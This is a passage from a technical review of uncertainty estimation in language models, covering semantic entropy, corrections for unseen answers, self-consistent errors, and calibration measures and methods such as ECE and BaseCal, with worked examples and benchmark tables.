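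$$\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big] \approx \big\|\nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big\|^2$$

This takes one extra backward pass instead of several training runs. But it covers only the neighbourhood of one trained model, the restriction Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn about.

Grünefeld and colleagues applied the estimate to the written reasoning of five small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics and logic puzzles. At each step, they computed it for the next token and for the model's final answer. When the final answer was wrong, the estimate was higher than usual for the next token but lower than usual for the answer. They suggest that the models took poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembled their training data.

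If that is correct, a score meant to reveal missing knowledge would make wrong answers look safer. Another possible explanation is that the gradient shrinks when a probability is close to 0 or 1. With two options, the squared derivative of $p$ with respect to its logit is about 640 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. That probably isn't the full explanation, because a separate measure based on $p(1-p)$ was generally higher for wrong answers. Still, the researchers inferred the resemblance to training data from the gradient and did not check the data.

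The estimate also added little to error detection. A classifier using 30 features of the working, drawn from entropy, $p(1-p)$ and the gradient, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.81. Gradient features alone did slightly worse than entropy features alone or $p(1-p)$ features alone.

### Questions with several right answers

To test whether scores track epistemic uncertainty, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$ that was not concentrated on one answer. They took two sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated $p^*$ by counting statements of each answer in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Counts from other text collections gave similar distributions.

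They then measured how often each score correctly ranked pairs of questions by the model's divergence from $p^*$, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges below cover the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Iterative prompting, like the repetition test above, checks whether a model changes its prediction after it reads an earlier answer.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
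|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Mutual information across the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse when a question had several right answers. Performance also fell as the entropy of $p^*$ rose, and on the most open-ended questions many uncertainty scores tended to be lower where the models' errors were larger.

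These results are strong evidence against using such scores to estimate divergence from $p^*$, but divergence is not the same as a knowledge gap. A model that answers the fire-triangle question with "oxygen" 98% of the time, and with heat and fuel 1% each, is always correct and may know all three components. Its divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies is 2.18 nats. A model that guesses evenly among twenty substances and conditions, including the right three, is usually wrong, but its divergence is only 1.90 nats, so it has less epistemic uncertainty by this measure.

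Tomov and colleagues also conclude that hidden states contain no more information about epistemic uncertainty than the output distribution does. Their evidence is thin, because the MAQA set has only 468 questions and the probes had to predict a quantity that depends on how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. Ahdritz and colleagues' probes had an easier and more natural target.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, instead test uncertainty scores against correctness. They built 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third lacks a crucial detail, so the right response is to ask for clarification. They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and reported the average PRR.

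| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse once questions could have more than one answer, but the causes differ. Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers, even when the model is right. If a model knows ten equally good answers and gives each a probability of 0.1, each answer has a negative log probability of 2.30 nats.

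Unclear questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one interpretation confidently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The models failed to detect that the questions were unclear, but they might have been able to answer correctly under every interpretation, so the low scores don't necessarily hide a missing fact.

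The decline is less severe than in Tomov and colleagues' experiment, where some scores were no better than chance. The experiments' different targets probably explain much of the gap. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer, so a model that always says "oxygen" counts as correct. A score can therefore remain moderately useful for finding errors on open questions even if it does not measure how far the model is from the true distribution.

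### Adding information about ambiguity

If ambiguity distorts uncertainty scores, telling an error detector which questions are ambiguous should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with small networks that predict errors from uncertainty scores. One network handles ambiguous questions and another handles clear ones. The choice between them depends either on a reference label or on the output of a separate model that predicts ambiguity. These are the PRR values for Qwen3 14B:

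| Input and dataset | No ambiguity information | Reference label | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Iterative prompting, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that ambiguity information improves error prediction in every case. Oddly, predicted ambiguity often helps more than the reference labels, even though the predictions are poor, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA for this model. The researchers suggest that a continuous probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

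A simpler explanation is that the ambiguity model takes uncertainty scores as its input, so its output may carry extra information about errors. The results for iterative prompting on TriviaQA fit this explanation, since the predicted value nearly triples the PRR while the reference label does not improve it. When the error detector already has all six scores, the reference label adds only 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA. Even these gains may be too high, because the researchers tuned their networks on the same questions they used for evaluation.

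On a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, the reference label raised the PRR for all six scores from 0.499 to 0.967. This increase is weak evidence about uncertainty, because the evaluation accepts both "yes" and "no" for the ambiguous questions, so the label reveals that the answer will count as right.

### Defences of the decomposition

Some researchers accept that current estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty but think better estimates can separate them. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the 2025 paper that introduced MAQA found that entropy and agreement between sampled answers still reflect the model's uncertainty when questions have several answers. Tomov and colleagues reply that the MAQA paper used a different setting, in which models had to list all the valid answers at once. That task is less open-ended, because a complete list is closer to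 a single right answer.

Another line of work starts from the question. In clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model writes several clarified versions $C$ of an input $x$ and answers each one. The entropy of its answers $Y$ then splits into

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big]$$

The first term measures how much the answers differ between clarifications. The method treats this as aleatoric uncertainty and whatever remains after clarification as epistemic. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", a model might give a different but stable answer for each sport, in which case its uncertainty comes from the question. In an ensemble of models, by contrast, disagreement between the models counts as epistemic.

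Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, keep the distinction but object to estimating ambiguity from answers, because answers also depend on what the model knows. A model that knows only one champion may name that team for every sport, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also give different answers after two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. They prove that if each interpretation has exactly one answer and no two share an answer, the answers add no information beyond the interpretations.

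Their method therefore has a model generate clarifications but no answers, groups the clarifications by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Across three benchmarks, the best version detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. The argument for leaving out the answers is convincing, but with an AUROC of 0.633, the method still misjudges many questions.

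It also covers only part of the problem, because Nahum and colleagues exclude clear questions with several valid answers, the cases Tomov and colleagues consider truly irreducible. Clarification could not narrow the fire-triangle question to one component without changing what the user asked for.

Even a perfect measure of ambiguity would not show how much a model doesn't know about a given question. Suppose two possible answers have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but the model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.33 nats, so subtracting the ambiguity from the model's entropy leaves zero, even though the KL divergence between them is 1.76 nats. For a calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' identity implies that the subtraction is correct on average over many contexts, but it can still be wrong for any one of them. It is most misleading when the model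 is confident in the wrong answer.

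## From tokens to meanings

A model can put nearly all its probability on one answer but spread it across many phrasings of that answer. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". These are different strings of tokens, so they split the probability, and an uncertainty score based on the strings rises even though they all name the same city. Dividing each string's log probability by its number of tokens reduces the penalty on longer phrasings but still treats the three as different answers.

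### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy as a solution:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true too. A separate language model checks both directions. It also reads the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything.
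3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s$ is a sampled answer. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses each group's share of the samples instead.

Suppose ten samples give "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over strings is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09 nats. All ten answers have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero. If the last three samples had been "Rome", the entropy over strings would still be 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy would be 0.61 nats.

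The entropy over strings equals the semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within each group. In the version with Rome, the wording contributes the remaining 0.48 nats. Grouping removes this part, along with any information about correctness that the wording carries.

### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with ten sampled answers per question. On TriviaQA, the 30-billion-parameter model gave an average of 3.89 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the meanings. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66.

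Their formula for estimating semantic entropy was flawed because it averaged the log probabilities of the observed meanings without weighting them by probability. For two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats instead of the correct 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) weighted each meaning by its probability in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. This version had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five datasets and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. The discrete version performed about as well.

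Farquhar and colleagues also applied the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. They split each biography into factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. Sampling whole biographies again would not work, because one version might start with the person's family and another with their career. The procedure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

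### Total uncertainty about meaning

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but also that they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. By contrast, *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. That label comes from the formula for ensembles, in which the entropy of any single model counts as aleatoric, so it doesn't imply that a better model would be equally uncertain.

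Semantic entropy is best understood as the total uncertainty about meaning that the model's answers express. Like token entropy, it can be equally high for a coin toss and for a missing fact, so a high value indicates ignorance only if the question has a single right answer. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that a high value also doesn't show whether the cause is a knowledge gap or something else, such as a failure to route information inside the model.

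### Contradictions between candidate tokens

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as long as generating one. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) try to isolate epistemic uncertainty from a single answer by checking whether the likely next tokens contradict each other. If probability is split between "699" and "499" after "$1,", the uncertainty is about the price, whereas a split between "an" and "the" reflects only a choice of phrasing.

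The method, KTC, takes the 24 most likely tokens at each position and finds which tokens most often appear next to each of them in Wikipedia. Two prices can replace each other in a sentence, so they tend to have the same neighbours, and KTC treats a large overlap as a sign of contradiction. Each pair gets a weight from 0 (complete contradiction) to 1 (none). KTC then combines the weights with the token probabilities:

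$$K = e^{-\tau(D - A)}, \qquad M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2} K\, \Pi^{1/2}}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2} K\, \Pi^{1/2})}, \qquad \mathrm{KTC} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The matrix $A$ contains the weights, $D$ has their row sums on its diagonal, and $\Pi$ has the token probabilities on its diagonal. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights affect the result. If all the tokens contradict each other, $K$ is the identity matrix and the score equals the entropy of the 24 probabilities. The score falls towards zero as the contradictions disappear.

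However, the score depends surprisingly little on whether the *likely* tokens contradict each other. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each and the other 22 have almost none. With $\tau = 0.3$, one of the recommended settings, the formula gives these scores:

| Pairs that contradict each other | KTC score (nats) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.69 |
| All pairs except the two likely tokens | 0.65 |
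| Only the two likely tokens | 0.08 |
| No pairs | 0.05 |

The 22 unlikely tokens mostly determine the result, because the matrix exponential links two tokens through everything they are both compatible with. KTC may still work in practice because, when the text calls for a price, the whole list tends to consist of prices. In that case, KTC would mainly detect positions that call for a particular kind of fact, as Ahdritz and colleagues' probes might.

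Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 698 human-annotated answers in four languages from 16 models. They split the answers into 9,359 claims and compared KTC with token entropy and with CCP, an earlier method that uses an entailment model to compare candidate tokens. The precision column shows the average share of flagged claims that were wrong, across thresholds that catch up to 20% of the errors. Each figure is the best among the settings they tried.

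| Method | AUROC | Precision | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.673 | 0.70 | 3% |
| KTC | 0.680 | 0.78 | 6% |
| CCP | 0.691 | 0.69 | 40% or more on a GPU |

KTC's overall advantage over token entropy is therefore tiny, but its most confident warnings are more reliable. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, since 30 settings were tried for KTC and three for token entropy on the same data. With its settings unchanged, KTC also did better than token entropy on another 4,673 answers with automatic labels, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.737 and a precision of 0.94 against 0.89. CCP matched KTC's precision there and had a higher AUROC, 0.775.

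The claim that KTC isolates epistemic uncertainty is not convincing. Given the prompt "Name a month with 31 days", a model might split its probability between "January" and "March". Different months have an average weight of only 0.24, so KTC would treat these answers as strongly contradictory even though both are right. Different animals have an average weight of 0.83, nearly the same as synonyms at 0.86, so KTC may treat real uncertainty about an animal as a choice of wording. KTC can filter out some uncertainty about phrasing, but the uncertainty that remains doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge.

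### Errors in the grouping

Semantic entropy also depends on a second model's judgment of which answers mean the same thing. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand, their entailment model's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. In the Paris example, if the entailment model made the single mistake of separating "The capital is Paris" from the other two phrasings, the semantic entropy would rise from zero to 0.61 nats, the same as if three of the answers had been "Rome".

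Some groupings are debatable rather than wrong, because whether a difference between answers matters depends on why someone is asking. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

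A grouping method can also merge answers that mean different things, which hides real disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D. A method that treated similar text as equivalent could easily merge the two. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers by the similarity of their vector representations, with a threshold of 0.75 that native speakers helped choose. Raising such a threshold merges fewer distinct answers but splits more paraphrases.

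A method can fail altogether if its entailment model is poor. In Dentan and colleagues' experiments, CCP's AUROC was at most 0.57 with a 70-million-parameter entailment model but reached 0.69 with a 350-million-parameter one.

### Answers missing from the sample

A small sample usually makes the estimate of semantic entropy too low. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, all ten samples will be Paris about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will be zero instead of 0.33 nats. A model that has stored nothing about a company might spread its probability evenly over 100 founding years. The true semantic entropy is then ln 100, or 4.61 nats, but the discrete estimate from ten samples cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

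Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapt one of their solutions, the Good–Turing estimate. It takes the share of samples whose meaning appeared only once as an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all the meanings that have not appeared. If ten samples contain five meanings that appear 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times, the missing mass is 3/10. A standard correction then lowers the observed shares $\hat p_i$ to $q_i = (1 - 0.3)\,\hat p_i$ and gives extra weight to meanings that a small sample would probably miss:

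$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{q_i \ln q_i}{1 - (1 - q_i)^{n}}$$

With $n = 10$ samples, this raises the estimate from 1.36 to 1.81 nats, but the correction is uncertain with so few samples. *SENECA* (2026) cites a worst-case bound on the Good–Turing estimate that, for ten samples, corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.25 in the missing mass.

McCabe and colleagues' own version combines the Good–Turing estimate with another estimate of how many meanings the model could produce. They tested it on five models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the reference. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the uncorrected ten-sample estimate had a mean squared error of 1.64 to 2.04, which their correction reduced to between 0.69 and 0.83. The corrected estimate also detected wrong answers better than the other estimators of semantic entropy. *Mind the Unseen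 Mass* (2026), which proposes a related correction, finds that the gains come mostly at the smallest sample sizes.

In McCabe and colleagues' comparison of ten methods for detecting errors, two estimates of the number of meanings ranked above every estimate of semantic entropy, even though they ignore how probable each meaning is. A more accurate estimate of entropy is therefore not always better at detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues caution that all these scores measure semantic diversity rather than factual error.

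Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, use the missing probability as an uncertainty score. They add up the model's probabilities for the distinct strings it produced and subtract the total from one. Each string's probability must include that of the token that marks the end of the answer. In their example, a model is asked where St Peter's Basilica is. It starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops (0.6) or adds "city" (0.4). Without the end marker, "vatican" has probability 0.8 and "vatican city" 0.32, which add up to 1.12. With it, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.32, so the missing probability is 0.2.

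On 500 TriviaQA questions answered by one Falcon model, this score detected errors about as well as entropy over strings, and it worked even with a single sample. But it reintroduces the problem that semantic entropy was meant to solve, because some of the missing strings may be paraphrases of answers already in the sample. If a model has produced only "Paris", the probability of "It's Paris" counts as missing. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores uncertainty among the observed answers, and they say it measures part of the total uncertainty, not specifically missing knowledge.

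### The same wrong answer every time

If a model answers "Rome" in all ten samples, the answers form one group with a probability of one, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten answers of "Paris" would get the same score, because the formula uses only the groups' probabilities and not whether the answers are true. A better grouping model would not change this, and neither would more samples if they all gave the same answer.

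In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's original answer. For four models on TriviaQA and a set of science questions, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

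AUROC values below 0.5 follow from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has an uncertainty score of zero, and no right answer can score lower. At best, these errors tie with every right answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Any right answer that the model does not give consistently scores higher than the errors, which pulls the AUROC below 0.5. The two results slightly above 0.5 presumably arose because the samples or groupings used for scoring differed from those used to identify the errors.

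Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that inconsistent errors declined sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. As models improve, semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Semantic entropy has the same weakness on questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and an AUROC of only 0.58.

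Reasoning before answering also makes a model's wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were identical in each comparison. The study took eight samples for each question in five benchmarks and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the questions they still got wrong might have been unusual. But when the analysis was limited to questions on which both modes made at least two errors, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

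This makes agreement between wrong answers weaker evidence that the model knows the fact, though it doesn't mean that reasoning makes a model less reliable overall. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes five identical wrong answers as a case where semantic entropy fails to capture epistemic uncertainty. Sampling can reveal a knowledge gap only if the gap makes the answers vary. Otherwise, any sign of the gap must come from something other than the answers' meanings. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small Qwen2.5 model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

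## Calibration tests and what they show

A calibration test checks whether a model's sampled answers vary by the right amount on average. For example, across questions where 70% of the model's samples give the same answer, that answer should be right about 70% of the time.

### Measuring miscalibration

For $N$ answers in $M$ confidence bins, often ten of equal width, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

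$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $B_m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.95, of which 51 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.55, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

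ECE depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big(1 - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big)$$

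In the example, miscalibration contributes only 0.007 of the Brier score of 0.184. The rest comes from right and wrong answers that have the same confidence. For the same reason, a model whose confidence is always 0.6 and whose answers are right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.24.

Researchers test calibration at several levels, and a model can pass at one level and fail at another.

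| Level | Confidence | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Probability of a token | How often the text continues with that token |
| Multiple-choice letter | Probability of A, B, C or D | How often that option is right |
| Whole answer | Share of samples with the same meaning, or average token probability | How often the answer is right |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | How often the answer is right |

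Early tests measured the probabilities that models assigned to the option letters in multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that pretrained models were well calibrated on these questions, and that calibration improved with model size. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that the pretrained GPT-4 was also well calibrated, but that its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. Because an option letter is a single token and a whole answer, these results don't show whether models are calibrated on answers they can phrase in many ways.

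### Why predicting text should produce calibration

A miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple correction. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that gives its favored answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every phrasing of the favored answer by about 0.64 and rescale the total to one, which would bring the answer down to 60%. The average loss on these questions would fall by

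$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole texts. It separates the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability from the rest. If the model produces the texts above that threshold more often than they occur in the training data, scaling down their probability reduces the loss. The size of the gap between the two frequencies equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, so a model at a minimum has no gap. Having no gap is a weaker property than having a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

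Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version for answers grouped by meaning. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind, chosen separately for each level of confidence, would reduce its loss. They then assume that a model learns any easily learned correction during pretraining.

How easy a correction is depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. To make "Paris" answers rarer, the model must adjust probabilities from the first token. If a share $g$ of the answers that begin with a given token mean Paris, the model must scale that token's probability in proportion to $1 - g + sg$, where $s$ is the multiplier for Paris answers. With $s = 0.64$, the factor is 0.64 for a first token that always leads to Paris and 0.82 for one that leads there half the time. The model therefore needs to estimate how its answer will turn out before writing it, but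 it does not need to identify the right answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with these estimates needs only a small addition to make the correction. They do not prove that training would find that addition, so the explanation also depends on experiments.

### Tests on whole answers

Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from open families such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from TriviaQA, two sets of mathematics problems, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

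Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly. This held for short answers and full sentences, and even for models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were not better calibrated.

The SimpleQA results are the most relevant to knowledge gaps. A model that gets most of these questions wrong can be calibrated only if its sampled answers usually disagree. The same model is right more often on TriviaQA, so it could not be calibrated on both sets if its confidence were constant. Variation between samples must therefore reflect, at least on average, how much a base model knows about a set of questions.

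Base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed on it, so the models were underconfident. This fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

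The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because it focuses on common misconceptions. The guarantee is also weak for long texts. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a result from Braverman and colleagues that, in the worst case, a model with a small prediction error can still produce long texts whose entropy is far from the right value.

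### Calibrated models still state falsehoods

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement is a sign that the model did not know the date, which a single answer would not have shown.

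They also derive a lower bound on how often a base model makes such errors. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some small terms. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), makes a similar argument and notes that post-training tends to reduce such errors but worsen calibration.

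This trade-off applies when calibration means matching the training text. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. It would be miscalibrated in this sense, because it would give that reply far more often than the reply appears in the training text. Its confidence in the answers it did give could still have an ECE of zero. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a model that says "I don't know" when it lacks an answer and is well calibrated when it gives one.

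### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning favors a different distribution over answers than pretraining does. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training instead rewards right answers, a model that gives the likelier answer with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1 - p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Its samples then always agree, but the answer still has only a 60% chance of being right.

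Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models they tested were often overconfident. To see which training stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the pretraining loss to example answers, were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This agrees with their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with the pretraining loss.

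Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that supervised fine-tuning also worsens calibration. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 had an ECE of 0.163 after this stage, 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. When its base model rated the final version's answers, the ECE was only 0.027, so most of the increase seems to come from supervised fine-tuning.

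The two findings are compatible. Fine-tuning examples may differ greatly from trivia questions, in which case the theory does not predict calibration on trivia. Tan and colleagues also measure confidence differently, as the average probability of an answer's tokens.

### Using the base model's confidence

BaseCal uses the base model's better calibration. The post-trained model still writes the answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $x$, but the confidence comes from the base model in one of two ways.

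BaseCal-ReEval feeds the question and the finished answer into the base model and averages the probabilities that it gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

BaseCal-Proj avoids running the base model for every answer. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same text and collect their last hidden states. They then fit a linear map that closely approximates the base model's states from the post-trained model's. For a new answer, they apply this map, pass the result through the base model's output layer and average the token probabilities as before. Neither method needs answers labelled right or wrong.

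The table gives the ECE averaged over instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the models answer the other questions in their own words.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own token probabilities | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
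| Confidence stated in words | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Temperature fitted to labelled answers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Across all datasets, BaseCal-ReEval reduces the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16, and BaseCal-Proj reduces it to 0.19. Larger models also benefit, with BaseCal-ReEval lowering the ECE of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA from 0.21 to 0.04.

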